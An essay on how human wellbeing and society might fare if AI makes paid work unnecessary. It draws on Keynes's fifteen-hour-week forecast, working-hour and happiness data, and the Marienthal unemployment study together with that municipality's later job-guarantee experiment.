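# Human psychology and society after AI makes work unnecessary

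## The claim, its parts and how close AI is to making work unnecessary

Most adults spend much of their lives working for pay, but a job also fills their days and shows them that other people want what they make or do. If artificial intelligence (AI) came to do nearly all useful work, societies would need another way to distribute income, and people might need to find these other benefits elsewhere. Writers on the subject call such a society post-work or post-labour. The economist John Maynard Keynes raised this worry in 1930, when he wrote that solving the problem of scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose", as O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues recall in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). Keynes was guessing about a distant future, but forecasters now estimate when it might arrive, and there is a large body of research on people who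 lost their jobs, retired or never had to work.

### The argument

Pessimists tend to argue that people will suffer because they need work and AI will take it away. Stated in full, this argument needs five premises.

1. AI makes most human labour unnecessary: the economy could produce nearly everything people want without it.
2. People now get much of their status, their daily structure and their sense of being needed from work.
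3. These needs come from evolved psychology, or from institutions that change slowly, so they will outlast the jobs.
4. Substitutes for work do not arise by themselves.
5. The people who divide the gains from AI favour themselves and their own groups.

Work can become unnecessary without jobs disappearing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that very rich companies might go on paying employees long after those employees stop providing economic value in the traditional sense. These employees would still have a wage and a job to go to, but they would lose their economic purpose, which means both being needed because one's work produces something others want and feeling needed for that reason. They would stop being needed first, and perhaps stop feeling needed some time later.

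### Terms

Much of the research uses the social psychologist Marie Jahoda's distinction between the manifest benefit of work, which is income, and its latent benefits, which are unintended. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of studies of people who do not work, lists five latent benefits: time structure, social contact, status and identity, regular activity, and a purpose shared with others. For a bus driver, the wage is the manifest benefit, while having to be at the depot at five and seeing the people there are latent benefits. A monthly payment from the state could replace the wage but would not by itself replace the latent benefits.

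Whether people without work are happy depends on what researchers measure. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement of their life as a whole, while daily mood is how they feel from hour to hour. A man who has been laid off may enjoy his afternoons fishing and still tell an interviewer that his life is going badly. Chan and colleagues describe research that found roughly this pattern on average. The unemployed reported significantly lower life satisfaction than the employed but about the same daily mood, because they had swapped working hours, which many people dislike, for leisure. A prediction that people without work will be miserable could therefore be right about their life satisfaction but wrong about their daily mood.

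Status is the respect and standing a person has among others, as when a surgeon mentions her job at dinner and the other guests listen. Part of status is positional, meaning people value it because few can have it, so economic growth cannot supply it to everyone. Group loyalty is the tendency to favour members of one's own family, nation, religion or party over outsiders, as when a voter wants generous pensions for fellow citizens and none for foreigners.

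### Whether the needs would outlast the jobs

The premise about lasting needs has two alternatives, and much depends on which is true. O'Neill and colleagues lean towards the evolutionary one. They write that human brains evolved in an age of scarcity, so radical abundance could make people worse off. Their evidence is that the unlimited pursuit of pleasure can leave people unable to enjoy anything, but this is more about abundance than about work.

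The evidence for institutions is better, and most of it concerns the norm to work, the social expectation that an able adult should have a job. Chan and colleagues report a German study in which unemployed people's life satisfaction rose significantly when they reached retirement age. Their income and daily routine hardly changed. The main change was that they were now classed as pensioners, whom nobody expects to look for a job. A British study found that unemployment did less psychological harm when a person's partner, the other adults in the household or people of the same sex in the region were also out of work.

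If the pain of unemployment comes mostly from the norm that people should work, joblessness could be easier to bear when nearly everybody is jobless than it is today. The worst period would then be the middle of the transition, when some people have been displaced and the rest still judge them by that norm. Chan and colleagues expect something like this, but they also note that the rise in deaths after job loss is larger where local unemployment is high. Having many other unemployed people around seems to ease the distress of job loss but not the added risk of death.

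Some people in history had neither jobs nor any need of them. Asterisk's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* draws on the memoirs of the courtier Saint-Simon to describe the court of Louis XIV, where courtiers had plays, operas and week-long feasts but were mainly occupied with intrigue. This substitute for work arose by itself, kept everyone busy and gave them plenty of status to fight over, but few people would pick it as a model. The premise that substitutes do not arise by themselves is more plausible if it is limited to *good* substitutes that are open to most people.

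### Three conclusions that people run together

People who accept the argument often conclude that individuals will fare badly, that social order will suffer, and that people will share the gains badly. Each conclusion needs different support. Losing the latent benefits of work would hurt individuals even if everyone got an equal share of the money. Self-interest and group loyalty would distort the sharing even among people who had found fulfilling ways to spend their days. The conclusion about social order also requires that unhappiness or poverty lead to unrest or bad government, which none of the five premises establishes.

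In Denmark, job loss has harmed individuals without society collapsing. The country has a robust welfare system, yet a study of plant closures there, cited by Chan and colleagues, found that mortality among workers who lost their jobs was 79% higher in the year of displacement and still 11% higher twenty years later.

Wealth from AI could be shared badly without the other two problems arising. A rich country could own the AI companies, pay each citizen a large dividend and send nothing abroad, while its people remained content and peaceful and its clubs and churches stayed full. Democratic order could also decay among comfortable, contented people if their rulers no longer needed their labour and so, as Amodei fears, no longer needed to heed them.

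The British public seems to treat at least two of these questions as separate. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports a survey in which six in ten people thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates, but only one in five thought it would create civil unrest.

### How near the first premise is

AI may soon be capable enough to make work unnecessary. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecast dates on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They also think that, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's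 best human researchers working without AI.

Their biggest single piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even their model's most aggressive forecast.

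These forecasters have now been wrong in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November they were reporting an AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. A range as wide as 35–65% seems about right for a forecast that depends so heavily on one estimate about one company.

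White-collar work is also only part of all work, and employers do not hand a task to AI as soon as AI can do it. Amodei still expects the rest of work to follow, despite the usual objection that people have always found new jobs.

He accepts the usual story as far as it goes. A machine first takes over part of a job, the worker becomes more productive at what remains, and wages rise. Even when machines do 90% of the job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Employment in that trade collapses only when machines do almost everything, and workers then move to another trade. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and their descendants went into factories and later offices.

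Amodei doubts that displaced workers will move into new jobs as they did after earlier technologies. AI is improving faster than people can retrain, but speed alone would only make the transition more painful. The more serious problem is that a technology that matches the general range of human mental abilities will be good at both the old jobs and the new ones. Developers also look for tasks where a human would still be useful and train the next model to do them. He thinks physical work will need people somewhat longer, until AI speeds up robotics.

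Economists also object that, because of comparative advantage, people who are worse than AI at every task could still earn a living by specialising in what they are least bad at. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, even tiny costs of dealing with humans could make the trade not worthwhile, and that wages might be very low even if the trade went ahead. The point about wages seems right, and it matters for income, but it matters less for the sense of being needed, which a badly paid job can still provide.

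Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that AI will beat humans at essentially everything within a few years if the current exponential trend continues. He grants that this is not certain, but points out that the trend has held for a decade. He also made the well-known prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, but he agrees that AI was probably not displacing jobs when he wrote.

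### Jobs in 2026

Labour statistics mostly support him on that, with a disputed exception for young workers. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. It found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16% relative to less exposed work, after controlling for shocks to particular firms, while employment of experienced workers held steady.

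The August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reports that, on a simpler descriptive measure, the employment gap between exposed young workers and their less exposed peers grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), an article about the revision on the Chinese business site Huxiu, explains that the gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners and does not mean AI cost 19% of young people their jobs. It also advises caution because the gap shrinks after controlling for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was widespread, and national surveys show a smaller gap than the payroll data. Brynjolfsson sees "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to a Washington Post passage quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

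Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the effect in US survey data for June to August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among new graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate and did not change the conclusion.

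Both findings could be correct. If a graduate cannot get a first job in programming and takes one in a shop instead, employment falls in an occupation exposed to AI, but unemployment does not rise.

Few workers report having lost a job to AI. In the summer of 2026, YouGov surveyed 1,250 American workers for the sociologist Jeffrey C. Dixon. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The question misses the effect in the payroll data, because people who were never hired had no job to lose. Still, at the end of 2026 the premise that AI makes most labour unnecessary is a forecast, so evidence about its consequences has to come from people who went without work for other reasons.

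### Which jobs, and what people think they would lose

Some have hoped that machines would take the drudgery and leave people the work they like. O'Neill and colleagues tested this idea on 417 occupations, using a Payscale survey of 2.7 million people. For each occupation, they averaged the share of people satisfied with their job and the share who thought their work made the world a better place. They then compared this average with two estimates of exposure to automation.

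With Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimates, the jobs more exposed to automation were clearly less satisfying. The fitted line puts an occupation certain to be automatable about 17 points lower on the index than one with no risk, and exposure accounts for about 27% of the variation between occupations. With Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 estimates for large language models, the technology behind chatbots, the relationship nearly disappears. The slope is slightly positive, and exposure accounts for about 1% of the variation. Teachers, therapists and senior executives are now among the exposed.

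The two results are not directly comparable because their exposure estimates measure different things. Both use the same 2013–15 satisfaction survey, so only the exposure estimates changed. Frey and Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over an occupation. Eloundou and colleagues estimated the share of its tasks that a language model, with suitable software, could cut to half the time or less. A teacher who marks essays twice as fast, for example, still has a class to teach. Even so, the 2013 pattern no longer supports the argument that the good jobs will go last.

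Many people think they would lose something that money would not replace. Chan and colleagues cite a US poll in which 67% said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity. For the poll, Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine robots and AI doing almost all paid work, and Bharat Ramamurti published the results in December 2025 in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Younger people and non-voters were the most attracted to a life of following their own interests, but even among them fewer than 30% thought it a good thing. On ownership, the most popular answer was that every citizen should have an equal share of the robots and AI systems. This answer is generous, but it is also compatible with group loyalty because it includes only citizens.

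*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, describes a later AI survey by the same pollster, Blue Rose, as a messaging document for the Democratic Party. The criticism concerns a different survey, but it is a reason to want another firm to repeat the question. A larger problem is that the 67% live in a society with a strong norm to work. Their answers show that the norm exists, but are much weaker evidence of how people would live once it had weakened. The word "purpose" is also a problem, as *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023) observes that people who call work a source of meaning define and use the term inconsistently.

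Amodei disagrees with the 67%. He thinks people don't have to be the best at anything to have a purpose, and that they can find one over very long periods in stories and projects they love. He says society needs to break the link between people's self-worth and the economic value they produce, which he sees as a matter of attitude, and that this transition could go wrong. He may be right that the link can be broken, and the German pensioners provide some support for this. But most workers were never the best at their jobs. A middling dentist knows there are better dentists, and her patients still need her. Amodei's point about being the best doesn't address what she would lose if they stopped needing her.

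## Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), published in the first year of the Great Depression, Keynes made the best-known forecast of a society that has outgrown the need to work. He predicted a fifteen-hour week within a hundred years, or by about 2030. Rich countries have become about as rich as he expected, but people there still work far more than fifteen hours a week. Economists disagree about why, and only some of their explanations would still apply if AI did the work.

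### The essay

Keynes began by calculating that if the stock of houses, machines and transport grew by 2% a year, it would be 50% larger after twenty years and about seven and a half times as large after a hundred. He also thought technical efficiency was improving by more than 1% a year. He didn't show exactly how he combined these figures, but he predicted that the standard of living in "progressive countries", meaning Europe and North America, would be four to eight times as high in a century. Even an eightfold rise would require growth of only about 2.1% a year.

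He then asked whether people would ever have enough, and divided their needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours have. They feel relative needs only when meeting them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". Keynes granted that relative needs may be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth. But he expected people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then turn to non-economic purposes. He did not explain why relative needs wouldn't keep them at work.

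Keynes worried about the adjustment. He wrote that nature had evolved human impulses for the struggle to subsist, so people without that struggle would lose their "traditional purpose", and he expected something like a general "nervous breakdown". His evidence was the people he saw around him. Wealth had taken away the household tasks of well-to-do wives, who could find nothing better to do, and most of the rich with "no associations or duties or ties" had failed disastrously at leisure. This evidence is thin and doesn't really support his evolutionary explanation. If people with duties and ties managed better, the trouble lay at least partly in how those without them lived.

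Keynes proposed a fifteen-hour week because he thought that for many ages "everybody will need to do some work if he is to be contented". People should share whatever work was left, he argued, and three hours a day would satisfy most of them. The figure was a guess about how much work people need to be content, and he offered no evidence for it. Bibow (2024), in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, doubts that Keynes meant it as the norm for 2030. That reading seems fair, although most economists have treated the fifteen-hour week as a forecast for that year.

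### What happened

Keynes's growth forecast was right, or too cautious. Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, found that British income per person in 2011 was already a little over five times its 1931 level, although Britain had grown more slowly than most advanced economies. In *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), edited by Pecchi and Piga, Fabrizio Zilibotti calculated that growth had averaged 2.9% a year over half a century, which would mean a 17-fold rise over a full century. Bibow judged that the rich countries had exceeded the forecast by 2023.

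The figures below come from JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a Japanese compilation of OECD data that includes part-time workers. For comparison, a fifteen-hour week with no holidays would come to 780 hours a year.

| Hours per worker per year | 1985 | 2010 | 2024 | Change, 1985–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,882 | 1,810 | 1,796 | −5% |
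| Japan | 2,093 | 1,733 | 1,617 | −23% |
| United Kingdom | 1,613 | 1,492 | 1,512 | −6% |
| France | 1,654 | 1,528 | 1,491 | −10% |
| Germany | 1,666 | 1,425 | 1,331 | −20% |

If annual working hours kept falling at their average pace since 1985, Germany would reach 780 hours in a little over sixty years and the United States in about 460. JILPT warns that the data suit comparisons over time better than comparisons between countries, but some of the gaps between countries are too large to be explained by differences in measurement. *The countries that work the most hours produce the least per hour* (Olson, 2026) compares working hours with output per hour in 40 economies. Germans, Danes and Norwegians work roughly 1,330 to 1,400 hours a year and produce about $98 to $134 an hour, while Mexicans, Colombians and Costa Ricans work more than 2,150 hours and produce $22 to $32. More productive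 countries tend to work less, as Keynes expected, but the United States is an exception.

Annual working hours also leave out much of the leisure that people gained, because they took it in retirement. Crafts estimated that a 20-year-old British man in 1931 could expect fewer than five years of retirement, while one in 2011 could expect more than sixteen. Over a lifetime, the hours left for leisure and housework rose by 58%, slightly more than Crafts thinks Keynes would have predicted if he had made his forecast for a whole lifetime. Leisure alone rose by less, about 42%, because men now do more of the housework.

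People also work long weeks partly because their retirements are longer. A 65-year-old British man could expect to live another 11.4 years in 1931 and another 18.3 years in 2011. To spend the same amount each year, the man in 2011 would need about 1.6 times the savings, which most people build up by working.

### Why people kept working

A common explanation is that wants grew along with incomes. People now buy things that didn't exist in 1930, such as home computers and many treatments that prolong life. The economist Robert Frank, writing in Pecchi and Piga's collection, adds that people also want better versions of what they already have, and that this demand for quality has no limit. This helps explain why people did not stop at eight times the income of 1930, but not why Americans work so much more than Germans, who can buy the same computers and medicines.

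In the same collection, Gary Becker and Luis Rayo look at where people's income comes from. A pay rise makes workers richer, so they can afford more time off, but it also increases the income they give up for each hour off. A lawyer who earns £200 an hour gives up £200 for every hour she spends fishing. The English gentlemen whom Keynes had in mind lived on land and investments, so they lost no income by taking an afternoon off.

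Of these explanations, this is probably the most important for a future with AI. People who live on dividends or state payments because nobody will pay much for their labour are in the gentleman's position, not the lawyer's. Keynes's forecast failed in a century when an hour of work bought more and more, so we can learn little from its failure about what people would do if an hour of work bought almost nothing.

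The gains were also unequal. Keynes reasoned about the average person, but Benjamin Friedman argues in *Revisiting Keynes* that growing inequality in the last quarter of the twentieth century left most American families with no real increase in income. Those families never reached the point at which Keynes thought they would work less. Richard Freeman adds that inequality gives ambitious people a reason to work longer, because it widens the gap between doing well and doing moderately well.

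British time diaries fit Freeman's account. According to Crafts, highly educated men did about 36 minutes less paid work a day than the least educated in 1974, and about 13 minutes more in 2014. Americans also work longer hours than Europeans and have a more unequal society, which fits too, but this is weak evidence because European countries also have cheaper education and stronger protection for workers.

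Some people like their jobs. Freeman points out that people meet at work, and that 40 to 60% of American workers have dated someone from the office. Edmund Phelps thinks Keynes missed the pleasure of having new problems to solve. They are surely right about some people, but workers used some of their gains to take more time off, which counts against enjoyment as the main reason people still work more than Keynes forecast. British men had 2.2 weeks of holiday a year in 1931 and 5.8 weeks in 2011, and they also gained more than a decade of retirement. People who worked mainly for pleasure would be unlikely to have bargained for more time off. How people respond to a windfall, such as a lottery win, is a more direct test.

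### Ten houses by a lake

Of the explanations, Keynes came closest to seeing competition for status. People compete for status through positional goods, which growth cannot supply to everyone.

In a hypothetical town of 100 households, the lake shore has room for ten houses. Every household wants one and will pay up to five times its yearly income. The ten richest households buy them at a price just above what the eleventh richest can offer. If the eleventh earns £60,000, each house sells for a little over £300,000. If every income in town then doubles, the eleventh household can offer £600,000, so the price doubles and the same 90 households go without. Those households can all afford a second washing machine, because factories can make more of them, but the shore still has room for only ten houses.

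Working harder doesn't help them as a group either. The eleventh household could take on weekend work to outbid the tenth, and the tenth could do the same. Both would lose their weekends, and there would still be only ten houses. A town in this position can grow richer for a century without its people feeling able to cut their hours.

The example makes the problem look worse than it usually is. Builders can sometimes open up another lake, and some households would rather have a garden. The people in the town also don't need to be snobs, since they may all just like the view. Frank agrees with Keynes that the conscious wish to outdo one's neighbours plays a minor part in the economy, but he thinks people judge quality by what others around them have, which affects what they buy in much the same way. Economists have not settled how many hours of the working week this accounts for.

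### Income, happiness and meaning

In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson shows that income matters to happiness beyond its effect on people's position relative to others. If only position mattered, Keynes's eightfold growth would not have made people happier on average. In Gallup polls from 2019 to 2021, the correlation between a country's average life satisfaction and the logarithm of its income per head was about 0.8. On a logarithmic scale, equal percentage gains in income go with equal gains in satisfaction. Going from £20,000 to £40,000 adds about as much as going from £40,000 to £80,000, so £1,000 does more for a poor household than for a rich one. Stevenson finds no clear income beyond which the gains stop.

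Stevenson also reports that the link between income and life satisfaction is about as strong within countries as between them. Within a country, a higher income buys more goods and also raises a person's rank. The average person in a rich country has more goods than the average person in a poor one, but both rank in the middle of their own country. If rank mattered a great deal, income should therefore matter more within countries than between them. The similar strength suggests that rank adds little to life satisfaction, unless people also compare themselves with foreigners.

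Since the early 1990s, the share of Americans who call themselves "very happy" has fallen, although the country has become richer. Stevenson thinks this may be partly because the richest took a disproportionate share of the gains, and extra money adds least to their happiness. She also points to loneliness. Americans spent about 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, and most of the fall came before the pandemic.

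Money does much less for people's sense of meaning than for their life satisfaction. When Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, people in poor countries were more likely to agree than people in rich ones. The psychologists Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappears after accounting for people's religiosity. In 2024 the Japanese government began asking people to rate their *ikigai*, or sense of having something to live for, from 0 to 10. People with higher incomes gave slightly higher ratings, but volunteering and taking part in the community mattered much more. An AI dividend could therefore raise life satisfaction without doing much for people's sense of purpose.

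Stevenson's history of housework describes what happened after Keynes's remarks about idle wives. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed the hardest labour, but standards of cleanliness rose, and American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. Many felt that this work no longer had much point, a feeling Betty Friedan called "the problem that has no name" in 1963. Keynes was right that losing necessary tasks could hurt, but it was hardly a permanent breakdown, because women found other roles. The share of women in the labour force rose from under a third to 60% by the end of the century. For many, the new role was a paid job, a remedy that AI might take away.

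### Would people pay for human time?

The wish to stand out may have kept people working through a century of growth, and it might also keep them employed after machines can do everything. Suppose everyone owned a machine that made any product for free. Expensive trainers would no longer impress anybody, because the neighbours could have an identical pair. People who cared about status would look for something the machine could not make. Human time is an obvious candidate, since nobody has more than 24 hours of it a day. They might want a table that a carpenter spent a month on, or a cook who comes to the house.

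The cook has a machine too, so free goods would be useless as payment. She would want other people's time, or money to buy it, so there would still be wages, prices and jobs. The work would also have an economic purpose, because somebody wants what she provides. Shirtmakers already exploit a mild form of this taste for human work when they offer embroidered initials to make factory shirts look handmade.

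In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, makes a version of this argument with more evidence. He expects AI to make standard goods cheap and leave people with more to spend. They would spend more of it in what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay partly for a human being's involvement, as with teachers, nurses and live performers. Something similar happened when Americans left the farms. People can eat only so much, so they spent their extra income on other things.

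Imas also ran experiments on the taste for exclusive things. In work with Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that a random group of others could not buy it. In a later study with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44% and of AI-made prints by 21%. The difference supports the idea that AI involvement makes a thing feel less exclusive. But exclusivity still raised the value of the AI-made prints, and land or a machine-made limited edition can be exclusive too, so people who want to stand out don't have to hire anyone, as the lakeside houses show.

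Buyers may also come to prefer machines. In a 2026 conversation with Imas and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Phil Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, argues that people have invented thousands of new things to buy, so singers get a negligible share of spending. A Mongolian in the distant past might have expected people to spend all their money on singers once horses, yurts and yoghurt became plentiful. Trammell argues that AI would speed up such inventions. In his essay, Imas concedes that labour's share of income may fall, but he expects human labour to remain a substantial part of the economy.

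Singers are a narrow test, and Imas is right that care and education employ far more people. But the size of those fields doesn't show how many people would insist on a human. Until recently, for example, patients who wanted a therapist had to hire a human, so past spending on therapists can't measure that preference. Imas says economists lack the data, and suggests asking people what they would pay for a service with and without a human at each step. He also argues that evolution favors a preference for human company, because people who have it are more likely to find mates and pass it on. Even if that is true, it would work over generations, too slowly to protect anyone's job.

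The objection about servants seems to me more serious, because it applies even if the demand exists. In the thought experiment everyone owns a machine, so the cook can refuse a rude customer and still eat. If a few people owned all the machines, everyone else would have to sell their time to them on whatever terms they offered. In Pecchi and Piga's collection, the economist Robert Solow describes the extreme case, in which robots do almost all the production, wages are close to zero as a share of income, and workers can survive only if they own capital.

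This kind of work might be plentiful but humiliating. The customer is partly paying for the status of having someone at his service, which may come at the servant's expense. The owners also might not hire many people. Patel points out that Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it funds data centres.

Solow's remedy is to spread the ownership of capital more widely. A regular payment from the state would also let the cook turn down a bad employer, but Imas worries that it would make people dependent on whoever is in power. He thinks shares that people own outright would carry less of this risk, but sees a problem in choosing which companies' shares to give them.

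## Jobs lost and jobs provided: Marienthal and a refugee camp

Shares or a state payment could replace lost wages. It is harder to find out whether people would miss the work itself, because people who lose a job usually lose their income too. In the 1930s, a team from Vienna studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed, and psychologists have argued since then about which loss does the harm. Ninety years later, the same municipality guaranteed jobs to its long-term unemployed, and researchers in a refugee camp in Bangladesh compared giving people paid work with giving them the same amount of cash.

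### The village without a factory

Marienthal had about 1,500 inhabitants, who depended on one textile factory until it closed around the start of the Depression. Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, wrote that only eighty of them still had work. *The Marienthal Study*, by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria, reports less unemployment, with about half the workers unemployed and about three quarters of families affected. Paul Lazarsfeld directed the research, which ran from November 1931 to May 1932. Marie Jahoda wrote the main text of the book, *Marienthal*, published in 1933.

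Lazarsfeld required each of his ten psychologists to do something useful in the village, so that none of them would be there only as a reporter. They collected clothes in Vienna to give away at Christmas, and one of them got into people's homes by asking each family beforehand what it needed most. Others ran a sewing class and a gymnastics class, or helped to organise the local political groups. The women liked the sewing class but hated keeping household accounts, so the team made the accounts a condition of continuing the class. When a mother's list of meals looked too bleak to be true, the doctor scolded her for mistreating her children, and the team compared her indignant reply with the list. An ethics committee would probably stop these methods today, but they produced unusually detailed records.

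The villagers had more free time than ever and did less with it. Loans from the free library fell by half. People stopped reading newspapers, even free ones, and left political organisations that no longer charged a subscription. They became unpunctual and could not say how they had spent the day. The number of villagers who informed on their neighbours rose every year. Children also asked for less at Christmas, listing presents worth 1.50 schillings on average, compared with 4 schillings for children from villages with less unemployment.

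Family life held up better. Jahoda described most households as resigned, meaning they had given up making plans but still kept the home in order and looked after the children. The women coped better with their time than the men. Jahoda called them unpaid rather than unemployed, because running a house still filled their day. Even so, one woman told the team that the day she got back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and not only because of the money.

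Nobody in Marienthal rioted. In 1938, Eisenberg and Lazarsfeld reviewed more than 100 studies of unemployment and concluded that it tended to make people apathetic rather than radical. This counts against the prediction that mass joblessness leads to unrest, but it doesn't show that democratic government would survive. Austria's chancellor shut down parliament in March 1933, ten months after the team left Marienthal.

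### Was it the idleness or the poverty?

Jahoda later developed her list of latent benefits by working backwards from what the villagers had lost. Without the factory they lost track of the hours, so she inferred that it had organised their time. They also dropped out of their clubs and stopped arguing about politics, which suggested that work had given them social contact and a shared purpose. She concluded that these needs are deep-seated. Clubs and churches can meet some of them, but she thought only employment meets them all for so many people, because only employment is backed by the need to earn a living.

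The British psychologist David Fryer replied in the 1980s that she had underrated poverty. He argued that people cannot make plans and carry them out without money or any certainty about next month. A man who stops borrowing books may be too worried about the rent to read. Fryer also objected that jobs can do harm, since the time structure of a production line is no benefit to someone who hates it. With Roy Payne he interviewed eleven unemployed people who were short of money but used their time with purpose and did not seem to miss the latent benefits. Because these people were hand-picked, the study can show that such a response is possible but not that it is common.

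The records from Marienthal give Fryer some support. People there lived on about one schilling a day each, and half of all suppers were coffee with a little bread. Lazarsfeld sorted the villagers by attitude and found that average monthly income was 34 schillings among those he called unbroken, 30 among the resigned and 23 among the broken. But unemployment relief shrank the longer a person was out of work, so the poorest villagers had often been idle the longest, and either poverty or long idleness could explain why they gave up. According to the publisher's description of *Marienthal*, the Austrian dole left workers both destitute and idle, unlike American work relief under the New Deal. Because the villagers were poor and idle at the same time, the study could not separate the effects of the two.

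Peter Creed and Sharon Macintyre tested the two explanations together in Australia in 2001. They surveyed about 250 unemployed people on their financial strain, their access to each of the five latent benefits and their psychological distress. Financial strain and access to the latent benefits both helped predict distress, and financial strain was the best single predictor. So Fryer seems to have been right that poverty causes much of the harm, though Jahoda also seems to have been right that it doesn't cause all of it. Because the researchers surveyed people only once, they couldn't tell whether these hardships caused the distress or distress made people view their finances and daily lives more negatively.

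### What factory closures add

Research on the unemployed has a similar problem, because some people lose their jobs after they start drinking or fall ill. Studies of plant closures reduce this problem, because healthy and sick workers lose their jobs together. Chan and colleagues conclude from such studies that job loss itself causes harm beyond the effects of lower income, and that the harm worsens the longer a person stays unemployed.

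In the Danish closure study mentioned earlier, by Martin Browning and Eskil Heinesen, the extra deaths included suicides and deaths from traffic accidents and drinking. The 79% rise in the first year applies to a small risk. If 3 in every 1,000 such workers would normally have died in a year, a little over 5 did.

Denmark's welfare system makes destitution like Marienthal's an unlikely cause, but income still seems to matter. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found that among laid-off workers in Pennsylvania, mortality rose most for those who lost the most earnings. Most people who lose a job in a closure also eventually find another, so the 11% excess twenty years later is evidence of lasting damage from losing a job, and much weaker evidence about a life without one. None of these workers chose to stop working, and choice seems to be much of the reason retirees fare better than the unemployed.

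### A guaranteed job in the same place

Marienthal is part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, where the regional employment service ran a job guarantee from October 2020 to March 2024. A job guarantee is a public promise of a paid job to anyone who wants one and cannot find one. This one covered all residents who had been out of work for at least nine months. The economists Kasy and Lehner (2025) helped design the programme and evaluated it in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*.

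Participants trained for about two months. Some then took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers, but most of those who found work joined a new social enterprise that did childcare, gardening, renovation and carpentry for the area. Participants also proposed their own projects, including a furniture workshop, a bike trail and repairs to the local museum. The pay was the minimum for the trade, around €1,500 a month, compared with an average wage of about €3,300 in the municipality. The training was compulsory for people on benefits, but they could turn down a job without losing their benefits, and everyone who received an offer accepted it.

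Kasy and Lehner matched the 62 people in the first cohort into pairs with similar ages, education, health and work histories, then drew lots within each pair to decide who would start four months earlier. By February 2021, the early group had been due to start work two months earlier, and the late group had just begun training. The table compares the roughly 43 people who answered a survey that month. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The p-value is the share of random reshuffles within the pairs that produced a gain at least as large as the actual one, so a small p-value means chance is an unlikely explanation.

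| Measure | Early group | Late group | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective wellbeing | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.033 |
| All benefits of work | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| – Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| – Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.029 |
| – Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.057 |
| – Social contact | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.123 |
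| – Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.157 |
| – Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.173 |

The differences understate the effect of having a job. Assignment to the early group raised the share of days in employment by only about half, so Kasy and Lehner estimate that the effects of working were about twice as large, assuming the programme helped people only through the jobs.

Social recognition, the sense of having a respected place among others, is the only latent benefit that clearly rose. The researchers conclude that the programme brought large gains in time structure, social contact, shared purpose, recognition and activity, but the experiment can't support all of that. The gains in time structure, contact and purpose are the smallest in the table, and with so few people, none of the three can be told apart from chance.

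The experiment also cannot show whether Jahoda or Fryer was right. The early group's average income was €1,280 a month and the late group's was €888, and people with 44% more money may well feel more respected and get out more. Financial strain is also one of the six parts of the overall score. The other five, the latent benefits, still rose by 0.09 on average, but some or all of that rise may have come from the pay rather than the work.

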